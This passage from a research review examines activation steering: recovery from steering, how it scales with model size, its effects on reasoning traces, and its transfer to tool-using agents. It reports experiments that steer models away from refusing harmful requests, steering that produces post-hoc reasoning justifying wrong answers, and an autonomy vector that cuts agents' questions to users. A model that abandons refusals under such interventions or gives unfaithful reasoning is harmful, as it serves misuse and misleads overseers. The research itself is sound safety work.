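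Selection could also have widened the gap. The 447 answers appear to be successful corrections, so the last row of the table would leave out cases where the model restarted and failed. The continuations in the middle row were not filtered this way. But the model's own corrections followed a long off-topic passage, which should have made staying on topic harder. Sampling new steered continuations from the moment of each correction, and counting the failures too, would give a fairer estimate of the unexplained half.

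### Removing 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that contribute to restarts. They compared requests paired with their own answers to the same requests paired with the wrong answers, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two sets. Removing all 26 from the 70B model's activations during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts scored about the same as before.

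Removing random features with similar activity didn't reduce restarts, so the effect is specific to these 26 features. Successful restarts also fell on 20 new requests from other fields, from 5.0% to 3.8%. That test was smaller, with about 240 answers per condition, so the difference is about three answers.

It is less clear what the features do. About half of them were no more active on wrong answers than on right ones, and removing only the features that were more active on right answers also reduced restarts. Some have labels such as hesitation or the need to correct something. Removing those might make it harder for the model to phrase a restart, even if it detected the problem as well as before.

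The 26 features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages that led to a correction as they were in ordinary answers. Their activity began to fall before the correction, while a separate set of features, chosen for labels about apologies and mistakes, became more active as it approached. But the ordinary answers were on topic from the start, so the 26 features could be responding to any off-topic text. Comparing off-topic answers that led to a correction with those that didn't would show whether these features predict correction.

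### Recoveries the experiment didn't count

The judge missed any recovery without an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual returns to the topic, but it was unreliable. The answers it rated highest for recovery averaged 8.2 out of 10 from the judge but 3.3 from a human reader. It sometimes counted answers as recoveries when they had never gone off topic or were in another language. McKenzie and colleagues therefore excluded its scores from their results, and the true rate of recovery is unknown.

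*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways a model recovered after researchers wrote the start of its answer. Sometimes it broke off with a word like "wait", and sometimes it drifted back to its normal answer without comment. When the planted text was in an earlier turn, most recovery was silent, because a new user message let the model start afresh. Counting only explicit restarts could therefore miss much of the recovery in a long conversation.

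The experiment also used irrelevant concepts, not traits. An answer about body positions plainly fails to address a question about probability, but a malicious answer to the same question could stay on topic throughout. McKenzie and colleagues found that models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal, and most character traits are abstract. They didn't test steering towards harmful content. A model might notice that it was being cruel and apologise, but these results can't show how often that would happen. Only one model restarted at a sizeable rate, so they also say little about models in general. (A later section considers what resistance would imply about a model's objectives.)

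### The range of usable strengths in larger models

If larger models recover more easily from weak steering but still break down under strong steering, the range of useful steering strengths could shrink. The essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that this range will eventually disappear.

The essay reports an informal test of whether steering could make the Gemma 3 models call a caracara, which is a kind of falcon, an owl. The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in otherwise identical sentences. The author asked the models what type of bird a caracara is while increasing the steering strength, and checked for damage with five simple programming problems. The smaller models gave the false answer while they could still program, but the larger ones became incoherent first. On two more questions, about geography and planets, the range of strengths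 that produced a false answer without this damage also shrank with model size, though the author tried only the three smaller models on these.

Readers replied that the method was crude, and one recommended steering at more layers. The test also used only one pair of words per question. The author suspects that factual recall is a special case, because larger models may store a known fact redundantly across many layers, so that a single vector can't easily override it. That would make the result a poor guide to steering traits. One reader used a different method, which changes the model's weights instead of adding a vector to its activations, and reported no clear limit in models of the same family up to 12 billion parameters.

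Fonseca Rivera and Africa saw a similar breakdown in a more formal test. At the highest steering strength they used, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. But averaged over all strengths, steering produced the wrong answer in 21.2% of trials with this model and 24.2% with the 7-billion-parameter version, a small difference for models so far apart in size.

A weaker effect in larger models is easy to confuse with a narrower range. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered three sizes of Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions about refusing harmful requests. They described the peak effect with the curve

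y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives an effect of about 0.21 at 7 billion, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion, so nearly all the decline comes between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit three models almost whatever the underlying trend, so it is weak evidence for a scaling law. Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in larger models "drowns out" the vector. They didn't measure how much stronger steering the models could tolerate, which is what determines the range.

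Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found that steering worked over a wider range of strengths in the larger of two Llama 3 models. On multiple-choice questions, steering increased the intended behaviour up to a strength of about +2 in the 8-billion-parameter model and +6 in the 70-billion-parameter one, with similar peak effects. The larger model tolerated steering better when judged by coherence, which fell more slowly, but worse when judged by its score at strength +2 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. With vectors built from 89 examples, that score fell by 8.4%, while the smaller model's rose by 3.7%.

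Billa found that larger models can also be easier to steer. In the Pythia family, steering vectors worked for 5 of 23 concepts at 160 million parameters and for 9 at 6.9 billion, and the average effect more than tripled. Both measures levelled off above 2.8 billion. These models are far smaller than the one in which restarts were common, so steering could still become less effective at larger sizes.

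These studies used different strength scales and different standards of damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) proposes a clearer definition of how far a vector can steer a model. Researchers set a limit on lost accuracy, then choose the strength that changes behaviour most within that limit. The limit applies to each of three benchmarks, allowing for sampling error. Suppose strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 change a behaviour by 4, 9 and 15 points and could lower accuracy by up to 0.8, 2.5 and 6 points. With a limit of 1 point, researchers would choose a strength of 0.5, and with a limit of 3 points, they would choose a strength of 1.

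Raj then checked the chosen strengths on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5% of the nonzero settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did, and raising the limit to 5 points added little. Some settings that passed also damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks, so this range depends on which abilities the researcher protects.

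Raj also reports each push as a fraction of the residual stream's average length, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues do. Hao and colleagues multiply the raw vector instead. If the larger model's vector were only a third as long, relative to its residual stream, as the smaller model's, then +6 in the larger model would be the same relative push as +2 in the smaller one, and the larger model's wider range would be partly due to the units. Raj's four models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so comparing them can't show how the range changes with size.

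## Steering models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace gives the model more chances to detect and correct the effects of steering, as Llama 3.3 70B occasionally did within its answers. But it also gives the steering vector more text to influence, all of which the model reads before it answers.

### Separating the trace from the activations

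Steering can change a reasoning model's answer directly, by altering the activations from which the model computes it, or indirectly, by altering the words of the reasoning trace that leads to it. Both happen in an ordinary steered run.

Steering can change a reasoning model's answer through the words of its reasoning trace or directly through its activations. To separate these effects, a researcher can let the model write the trace without steering, then steer only what follows. The words of the trace stay the same, so any change in the answer comes from the activations. The researcher can also remove the trace or have the model regenerate it under steering. Finally, the researcher can pre-fill an unsteered run with a steered trace, so that only the words carry over.

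In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) made all of these comparisons with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the traces of a larger reasoning model. They steered it away from refusing 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused without steering.

| Trace | Steering during the answer | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 0% |
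| Original | On | 39% |
| None | On | 70% |
| Regenerated under steering | On | 94% |
| Regenerated under steering | Off | 48% |

Steering the activations alone adds 39 points, and the steered trace alone adds 48. If the two effects were additive, the combined rate would be 87%. The measured rate was 94%, but with only 100 requests the standard error of that 7-point difference is also about 7 points, so there is no good evidence that the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects.

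About half of the full effect remained when the researchers switched the vector off and kept only the text written under steering. This is direct evidence that such text can sustain a behaviour by itself, which the tests of brief steering in long answers did not settle.

The exact rates are less certain than their order. The classifier that labelled the answers agreed with human labels on 86% of a separate set of 50 answers, and the steered rates appear to come from the best of several settings.

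### Whether the reasoning counteracts the steering

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trace actively works against steering, because the vector succeeded less often with the original trace (39%) than with none (70%). In their account, the trace partly rebuilds the refusal signal as the model generates text. The experiment doesn't show that the model notices the interference and resists it, although this description makes it sound that way.

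The model wrote the original traces before any steering, so they can't be a response to the vector. Each had also led to a refusal. The result shows that earlier text can outweigh a vector, much as on-topic text partly offset off-topic steering in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments.

In this model, reasoning under steering amplified the effect. The vector succeeded in 94% of cases with traces written under steering, compared with 70% with no trace. Any self-correction should appear in those traces, but at most six of the 100 runs could have ended with the model returning to a refusal, and in some of those six it may have refused throughout.

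The gap between 39% and 70% is also hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues don't report how often the unsteered model answers these requests without a trace. They chose requests that the model refuses in its normal format, and removing the trace changes that format, so some of the increase might come from the removal alone. A steered run with a neutral trace of the same length would show how much the content of the original trace matters, but they say they did not test this.

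Their broader conclusion is that a trace can reinforce a refusal or undermine it, depending on what it contains. That fits all five rates.

### Steering only the trace, or everything except the trace

A researcher can also steer the trace and stop steering before the answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of how steering towards emotions such as fear affects a model's choices, includes an initial comparison of this method with steering both the trace and the answer. In several tasks, the two methods produced broadly the same pattern of choices, which suggests that much of the effect passes through the trace.

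Unlike a transplant, this comparison leaves the altered cache entries in place, so it can't show whether the words alone would have been enough. It also used only one steering strength, which was fairly large.

*TrustMI* (2026) reports a test of the opposite arrangement, using a vector that represents how far a model trusts its user. Qwen3.5-9B wrote an unsteered trace before it acted on a task, and the benchmark matched harmful tasks with benign ones. Despite the unsteered trace, steering changed how often the model refused the harmful tasks and how well it carried them out.

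Steering towards distrust also did less damage to performance on the benign tasks when the model reasoned first. The score fell by 5.0 points with reasoning (from 73.7% to 68.7%) and by 14.6 points without it (from 68.6% to 54.0%). *TrustMI* suggests that reasoning limits the damage, but the runs with reasoning also had a token budget four times as large, which may have helped.

This result is compatible with the low success rate that Yang and colleagues found with a fixed trace. Their traces had already led to refusals, so the vector had to overcome text that favored refusal. In *TrustMI*, the model wrote a new trace each time. The paper calls its method "user-turn steering", and if that means adding the vector at the user's message, the model could attend to the altered cache entries while it wrote the trace. The trace would then be unsteered only in the sense that the vector was not added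 to its own tokens.

### Traces that justify the steered answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, examined how steering affects a model's reasoning. They asked five chat models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to reason step by step about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. To build the steering vector, they took activations at the last token before the reasoning began and subtracted the mean for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the mean for those it answered "yes".

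This direction often predicted the answer before the model had written any reasoning. Given a question the model would answer "yes" and one it would answer "no", the direction ranked them correctly at least about 99% of the time for anachronisms and social norms, and 81% to 96% of the time for sport. It did so only 69% to 88% of the time for logical deduction, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most. The models presumably worked out more of the answer to those questions while writing their reasoning.

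When Cox and colleagues added the vector throughout the trace and the answer, it often turned correct answers into wrong ones. Perpendicular vectors of equal length did so less often. Sometimes the trace changed to support the new answer. In one example, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then answered that a sentence about him was plausible. In other cases, the trace stayed accurate but the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then answered that this claim was implausible.

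Cox and colleagues argue that the contradictions show the model can reach an answer without relying on its written reasoning. But they were still steering when the model wrote its answer, so the vector may just have made one option more likely at that point. Stopping the steering just before the final sentence would test this.

They also had a judge model classify the reasoning behind the changed answers. In a random sample of 200, it found 47 traces with false premises that supported the answer and 40 with true premises that didn't. Another 108, more than half the sample, had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. This combination became more common as the steering strength increased. The sample included only changed answers, so it doesn't measure how often a trace corrected the steering.

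Experiments without steering show that the trace affects answers much more in some tasks than in others. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but it changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers about sport, so the missing control in the refusal experiment matters. Replacing the trace with a subtly wrong one changed 52% to 78% of answers about anachronisms, compared with 10% to 38% about social norms. The 48% that Yang and colleagues found for transplanted traces may therefore be specific to refusal.

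Cox and colleagues repeated the steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason before it answers. The vector changed answers barely more often than a random perpendicular vector did, even for anachronisms, where the vector still predicted the answer well. The researchers suggest that a reasoning model depends less on an early guess and more on what it writes in its reasoning trace.

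This vector could have failed where the refusal vector succeeded because a model may work out a factual answer only as it reasons. A direction taken before the reasoning would then contain little of what determines the answer. But the two experiments used different models, so the difference in results could instead come from their training. Nothing in the result suggests that gpt-oss-20b detected the vector and resisted it.

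### Steering how a model reasons

Steering can also change the way a model reasons. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) looked at behaviours such as expressing uncertainty, testing an idea on an example, and abandoning one approach for another (backtracking). Another model labelled these behaviours in reasoning traces for 500 tasks. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations over the labelled passages and the token just before each passage, then subtracted the average over the whole dataset.

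They tested the vectors on 50 new tasks in three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Adding a vector generally increased the share of the trace that showed the behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that share. Vitenko's vector, described in the section on long answers, similarly removed expressions of doubt.

Steering can determine whether a model writes out its reasoning. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) made Qwen models reason step by step even though the prompt contained a command that turns reasoning off. The effect was limited on questions that mainly required recalling a fact, where some models wrote that step-by-step reasoning was unnecessary. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), increasing a single feature associated with expressions of surprise made the model change perspective more often, while reducing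 it made the reasoning more linear.

These results make it harder to tell when a model is correcting itself. If adding a constant vector can make a model backtrack, then "Wait, let me reconsider" isn't in itself evidence that the model has found a mistake. Venhoff and colleagues measured how often models backtracked, but not whether they did so after a mistake or whether their answers improved.

Their vectors could still help test whether backtracking causes recovery. A researcher could steer a model towards a trait while subtracting either the backtracking vector or a random vector. If the model recovered less often with the backtracking vector subtracted, backtracking would probably be part of how it recovers.

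### Correctness directions

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) asked whether models have a signal that their reasoning has gone wrong, and whether steering along it improves their answers.

The researchers trained a model with only 3 million parameters on a number game. The player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target and can return to an earlier state after a bad move. For example, a player with 2, 3 and 10 can reach 32 by multiplying 3 by 10 and adding 2. If the player starts by adding 2 and 3, only 5 and 10 are left, and they can't make 32. The game is simple enough that the researchers can check at every step whether the target can still be reached.

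Early in the trace, the model's activations already predicted better than chance whether its final answer would be correct. By the end, a linear classifier could rank a successful trace above a failed one about 94% of the time. By then the trace usually contains either a solution or a series of failed attempts, which makes the late figure less impressive.

Steering along these directions didn't reliably help. The researchers tried the classifier's direction, the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect traces, and a vector optimised to make correct answers more likely. They compared steered and unsteered answers to the same 256 problems. In the best results for steering attention heads, the average-difference vector corrected five answers and spoiled four, while the optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three. Steering all the heads with the classifier's direction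 corrected three and spoiled seven. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

Nwadike and colleagues suggest that correctness may have a nonlinear representation that a single direction can't capture. A simpler explanation is that correctness doesn't correspond to any one action. The right next step might be a multiplication in one problem and a return to an earlier state in another, so steering in the same direction can't produce both. Backtracking and doubt have a recognisable form across problems, which would make them easier to steer.

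The model was tiny and had learned only one game, so larger models may differ. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about directions that predict behaviour. Even if a researcher can use one to detect malice in a model's trace, the model may not use it to decide what to do next.

### Recovery from planted errors

Reasoning models can correct mistakes without mentioning them. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in reasoning traces and let the models continue. They tested three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B.

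On grade-school problems, the DeepSeek models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in the trace but still gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. On harder mathematics problems, these silent recoveries made up 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its trace more often, in 42.7% of the grade-school cases and 81.9% of the harder ones. It recovered silently in another 20.1% and 10.8%.

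Silent recovery still occurred when Phan and colleagues tested two other explanations for it. They used newly written questions to check whether the models had memorised the answers to the public ones. They also hid the question, so that the model had only the faulty trace to work from, to check whether the models had ignored the trace and solved the problem again.

The models recovered from their own mistakes much less often than from planted ones. On the ordinary grade-school problems, 17.5% of the traces from the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached a wrong conclusion. Only about one in nine of these led to a correct answer, and the rate was no higher for the other models or on the harder problems. This is probably because the model could easily have avoided the planted errors, whereas its own errors tend to occur where it lacks the knowledge to avoid them.

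An error caused by steering would have something in common with both kinds. The unsteered model could have avoided it, which should make recovery easier. But if the researcher keeps adding the vector, the vector also affects the model as it checks its work. Planted errors therefore can't show how often a model would recover from steering.

A false sum conflicts with arithmetic the model knows, while a trace that leads towards answering a harmful request needn't contain any factual error. This difference could partly explain why models silently recover from false sums, but transplanted traces led a model to give up its refusals.

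Phan and colleagues then built a "critique vector" from activations during the final answer. They averaged the activations over runs in which a model had silently recovered, then subtracted the average over ordinary runs. Under the logit lens, the vector corresponded to words such as "Wait", "Nope" and "However". Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on grade-school problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%.

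The vector also helped models find mistakes in written solutions, though it sometimes made them reject correct ones. Gains on ordinary benchmarks were small. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one correct answer. Unsteered scores also varied between tests. Qwen3-4B solved 96% of the ordinary grade-school problems in one test and 57.7% in another, so small differences should be read with caution.

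This doesn't contradict the failure to steer along correctness. The critique vector seems to make a model check its work, which helps if there is a mistake it can recognise, but the vector doesn't supply the right answer. Phan and colleagues did not test whether the vector also helps a model recover from another steering vector.

### Trait steering inside a trace

None of these experiments steers a model towards a character trait and measures how often it corrects itself in the trace. No controlled test of this appears to have been published.

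The closest evidence of self-correction comes from gpt-oss-20b. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reports that, under a harmful trait vector, the model's reasoning sometimes returned to its safety policy and the model refused. This is a better candidate for self-correction than the refusal experiment, which used fixed traces, because the model wrote this reasoning while the vector was active. But the paper doesn't report how often this happened and includes no random vectors for comparison. The effect may also be specific to safety, since developers trained this model to consult its safety policies as it reasons, and a vector for flattery or exaggeration might not trigger the same response.

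*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) steered models during reasoning by adding or subtracting persona vectors in selected paragraphs of the trace. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose by 0.8 to 4.4 points in three models but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning. Any ability Phi-4-reasoning has to correct itself did not prevent this loss. But the experiment was designed to improve reasoning, and accuracy doesn't show whether the personas persisted.

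A judge that reads only the trace could miss corrections, because models don't always mention what influenced their answers. Steering them to acknowledge these influences more often has had limited success. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), steering raised the rate at which Gemma-3 12B acknowledged cues planted in science questions by only 0.07, and the effects in two smaller models roughly cancelled out. When the researchers transferred a vector between settings, its effect correlated strongly with how steerable the new setting was (0.87 and 0.97) and only weakly with how well the vector had worked in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22).

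A direct test would be to steer a reasoning model towards a trait throughout its reasoning trace, then score each paragraph and the final answer for the trait and for coherence. If the trait disappeared partway through, the researcher could cut the trace just before that point and let the model continue several times, with and without steering. If the model dropped the trait only without steering, that would suggest the vector had been sustaining it. If it did so equally often in both cases, it might be responding to the words already in the trace, without needing to detect the vector. To catch corrections that don't appear in the trace, the researcher could give the complete trace to the unsteered model and compare the answers.

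## Moving a steering vector from chat to a tool-using agent

A tool-using agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads an instruction and a list of tools, such as a web search or a database query, and writes a request to use one of them. A program carries out the request and adds the result, called an observation, to the text. The model then reads the updated text and writes its next request. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit. In ReAct, a common format for such agents, the model also writes a short thought before each request.

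Researchers usually tune a vector's strength on single chat replies, but a tool-using agent works under different conditions. Its prompt surrounds the user's request with tool descriptions and formatting rules, and tool results add text that the vector did not influence. A single token, such as the first token of a tool's name, can determine what the agent does next, whereas a trait in a chat reply can show over whole paragraphs. The agent's actions can also change the rest of its task, as when it deletes a file.

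### Half-effect strengths in chat and in an agent

*Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering in chat and in tool-using agents, using vectors that raise or lower a model's tendency to refuse requests. Each model received the same requests as plain chat messages and inside a ReAct scaffold, where dummy tools returned fixed values. The model recomputed the whole transcript at every turn, so cache build-up can't explain any difference between the two settings.

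In a revised analysis, Pinto measured how often each model refused coherently at a range of steering strengths and fitted an S-shaped curve for each setting. The midpoint of the curve is the half-effect strength. For the vector that raises refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, the half-effect strength fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent, so the agent needed 38% less steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 4.84 to 5.85, so the agent needed 21% more.

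The analysis covers eight such comparisons in six models, of which six passed the quality checks:

| Model | Effect of the vector | Change in half-effect strength, chat to agent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | More refusal | −12.4 | −13.7 to −10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Less refusal | −10.9 | −15.8 to −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Less refusal | −5.5 | −7.9 to −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | More refusal | −0.2 | −1.3 to 0.8 |
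| Llama 3.1 8B | More refusal | +1.0 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | More refusal | −886 | −945 to −806 |

Most of these vectors needed less strength in the agent than in chat. The direction of this change can be compared between models, but its size can't, because a unit of strength means something different in each.

The evidence that the shift can also go upward comes only from Llama. Under a stricter rule about which steering strengths to include, Llama's shift was still upward, but its interval, −0.03 to 1.59, included zero. The checks also made upward shifts harder to observe than downward ones, so these results can't show how rare upward shifts are.

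Pinto also tried to forecast the shift without running the agent. Pinto's preregistered forecast for Gemma 3 12B was that the half-effect strength would rise, but it fell sharply. Billa's logit-lens measure, which predicts how well steering works within one setting, was far worse at predicting the shift than guessing the average. For now, anyone who wants to steer an agent has to measure the strength curve in the agent itself.

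### Why a single gain ratio can mislead

The first version of this work had summarised each comparison with a gain ratio,

T = (change in behaviour in the agent) / (change in behaviour in chat)

measured at a chosen strength or averaged over a few. By this measure, the agent amplified a vector that lowers refusal by a factor of 1.45 in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.00 in Gemma 2 9B, but weakened it to 0.43 times its chat effect in Yi 1.5 9B. The revised analysis rejects the ratio as a summary because it can't separate how much steering the effect requires from how large the effect can become.

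Suppose that the effect in both settings follows the curve

effect = 1 / (1 + (m/α)⁴)

where α is the steering strength and m the half-effect strength. Let m be 33 in chat and 20.6 in the agent, as in the Qwen test. The two curves then have the same shape and the same maximum, and differ only in their midpoints.

| Strength | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.053 | 6.3 |
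| 20.6 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| 33 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.7 |
| 53 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.1 |

How much the agent appears to increase the effect depends on the strength tested: almost fourfold at 20.6, but hardly at all at 53. The first version gave a ratio of at least 3.68 for this behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B at a strength of 24, which lies between the two midpoints, where a shift alone can produce a large ratio.

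The same gain ratio can also have different causes. At strength 33, the ratio would still be 1.7 with identical midpoints if the effect in chat levelled off at 58% of its level in the agent. In the real data, Pinto compared the Llama results at each strength with those for vectors whose midpoint fell. In 9 of these 80 comparisons, the intervals for the gain ratio overlapped even though the midpoints had moved in opposite directions.

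Half-effect strength is also an incomplete description. A test of the fitted curves rejected the hypothesis that the agent's curve is the chat curve shifted sideways, so the real curves are more complex than the ones assumed above. Estimating half-effect strength also takes many more measurements. The first version tested 25 combinations of model, behaviour and layer at several strengths in both settings, but only one combination had enough well-spaced strengths to estimate it in both.

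Testing a wide range of strengths can also distort the estimate, because the highest strengths can make the model incoherent. For the vector that raises refusal in OLMo-2-7B, the fitted half-effect strength appeared to be 20.4 higher in the agent than in chat. But at a strength of 43, none of the 200 chat answers was coherent, and only two of the agent's were. The agent's measured effect had dropped from 0.23 at strength 30 to 0.01 at 43, and the fitting procedure treated this drop as part of the curve. Reading the midpoint directly from the data gave a shift of −3.6 instead. Pinto discarded the result, although it would have been a second example of an upward shift.

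### What changes inside the agent

Steering seems to affect the late layers about as strongly in the agent as in chat, despite the longer prompt, but the model responds to it differently. In three models, the first version measured how far steering moved the late layers along the vector, and the movement in the agent was 0.83 to 1.16 times as large as in chat.

Pinto tested several simple explanations for this shift. The residual stream was 9% to 14% shorter in the agent, which makes a steering vector of the same strength relatively larger. That would lower the half-effect strength in every model, but in Llama it rose. Steering also moved Llama's activations 19% further per unit of strength in the agent, which should have made steering easier. The vectors' origin in chat doesn't fully explain the shift either, because in one model, vectors extracted from agent prompts also had lower half-effect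 strengths in the agent.

The ReAct format is a more likely cause. In the first version's tests, the effect changed as soon as the model read the format, before any tool had returned a result. But the chat prompt also included an instruction to comply with requests, and the agent prompt did not, which may have contributed to the change. Removing that instruction had no clear effect in an earlier test, though that test covered only one steering strength in one model.

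Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found independently that format strongly influences agents. They removed parts of an agent prompt and measured how likely Qwen3-8B was to begin its reply with a tool call. The template that describes how to write a call was enough to make the model call a tool almost every time, and without it the model almost never did. A vector that affects whether an agent acts therefore counteracts or adds to a tendency that the prompt has already created.

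These experiments show that a vector built in chat can still work in an agent scaffold, but not that its effect lasts. Pinto's agents had at most a few turns, and the exact number wasn't recorded. At the half-effect strength, at least 73% of the Llama runs reached five turns, but the confirmed minimum was only 4% in the least certain of the accepted tests. A half-effect strength of 20.6 describes only these short runs, so it can't be converted into a rate of decay or used to predict the effect at step 200.

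### Steering the choice of tool

Tool-choice vectors provide a clearer test of transfer because the outcome is a single visible decision. Gong and colleagues used pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers averaged the difference in activations at the last prompt token over 300 pairs, then added or subtracted the resulting vector at only that position.

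The vector also worked on tasks other than coding. On new requests for web searches, database queries and emails, adding it always produced a tool call and subtracting it always prevented one. The researchers had adjusted the vector's length for each type of task but kept its direction the same.

They then applied the original vector in the middle of recorded agent runs from τ²-Bench, a test of customer support with tools. These prompts contained 5,000 to 16,000 tokens and 16 to 43 tools. Adding the vector produced a tool call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have replied in text. Subtracting it prevented 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

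The vector therefore works after a long history, which is relevant to persistence. But the researchers added it separately at each point they tested and scored only the start of the next reply. They didn't let the altered runs continue, so the result doesn't show whether changing one decision affects later ones.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, steered which tool a model calls. They averaged activations over two or three requests for each tool and subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a direction between them. In eight models, adding this direction switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of 210 pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering.

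However, this control is coarse. Steering never separated tools with nearly the same meaning, such as one for sending emails and one for sending messages. On a set of real programming interfaces, it often led to the right subject area, such as finance, but to the right tool in at most about a third of cases. This is partly because the main experiment steered the last layer at the last prompt token, which directly changes only the first token of the tool's name. If several names begin with "get", the model writes "get" and then completes the name it would have chosen anyway.

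After a successful switch, Gemma 3 4B sometimes still tried to answer the user's question, but with the wrong tool. Steered from a weather tool to a search tool, it searched for "weather in Tokyo". Steered from a translation tool to a calculator, it tried to enter the translation as a calculation. In another example, it dropped the translation and looked for a song called "hello". Supplying the new tool's name without steering led to similar changes, so the model may have just been completing the call it had begun. Either way, a vector can change an agent's action without giving it a new aim.

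### Whether a corrected decision is a repair

A researcher might use a steering vector to correct a mistake that an agent tends to make. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) examined how such corrections affect the decisions around them. Their models chose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking for more information, and saying that they couldn't help. A classifier read the model's activations and triggered a steering vector when it detected a particular kind of error.

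When a model has four options, steering it away from one mistake can lead it to another. In one test, Qwen3-8B called a tool in 87 cases where it should have said it couldn't help. Steering stopped the tool call in 52 of them, but the model then made the right decision in only 38 and a different mistake in the other 14.

Steering can also spoil decisions that were already correct. In Phi-3.5-mini, the classifier triggered steering on 93 decisions that were correct to begin with, and steering spoiled 52 of them. There was still a net gain of 55 correct decisions, so steering must have corrected 107 others. The net gain alone doesn't show how many decisions steering spoiled, because it would be the same if steering had corrected 55 and spoiled none.

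In three tests on new data, none of 59 random vectors matched the gain from the real steering vector, so the vectors weren't acting as mere noise. Li and Li still declined to call the results for Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 9B a repair, because the samples were too small to rule out chance. Their standard for repair also limits damage only as a share of all correct decisions. No model they tested met a similar standard based only on the correct decisions that steering touched.

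This audit tests individual steps of a task and stops before any tool runs, so it can't show whether the agent finishes the task or makes the same mistake again after reading the tool's result. A vector that improves one decision could still harm a long run if it worsens a few others that later steps depend on.

### Steering over several steps

A few studies steer an agent through a whole run. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B for five traits that matter in agents, including autonomy and persistence. The model worked on 50 tasks with prepared tool responses, for at most five turns each.

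Autonomy was the easiest trait to steer. At the chosen strength, the agent's questions to the user fell from an average of 1.04 to 0.12 per run, and its other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. The persistence vector, which was supposed to make the agent retry and vary its strategy, failed at every strength. Higher strengths suppressed the agent's questions without leading it to do anything else. This counts against the idea that a vector can install a lasting aim, but persistence was also the trait that the activations predicted least well, and five turns leave little room for retries. Yap scored each run as a whole, so the results don't show whether autonomy was stronger at the first turn than at the last.

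The autonomy vector worked when added while the model processed its prompt, but had no detectable effect when added only to the tokens the model generated. Yap concludes that the model's course of action is set while it processes the prompt. The first version of Pinto's work reported nearly the opposite for refusal, finding that the vector's effect has to be renewed as the model generates text. The two studies examined different behaviours and different architectures, since most layers in Yap's model carry information forward in a running state instead of a key-value cache. A test of persistence should therefore try both steering the prompt and steering the generated tokens.

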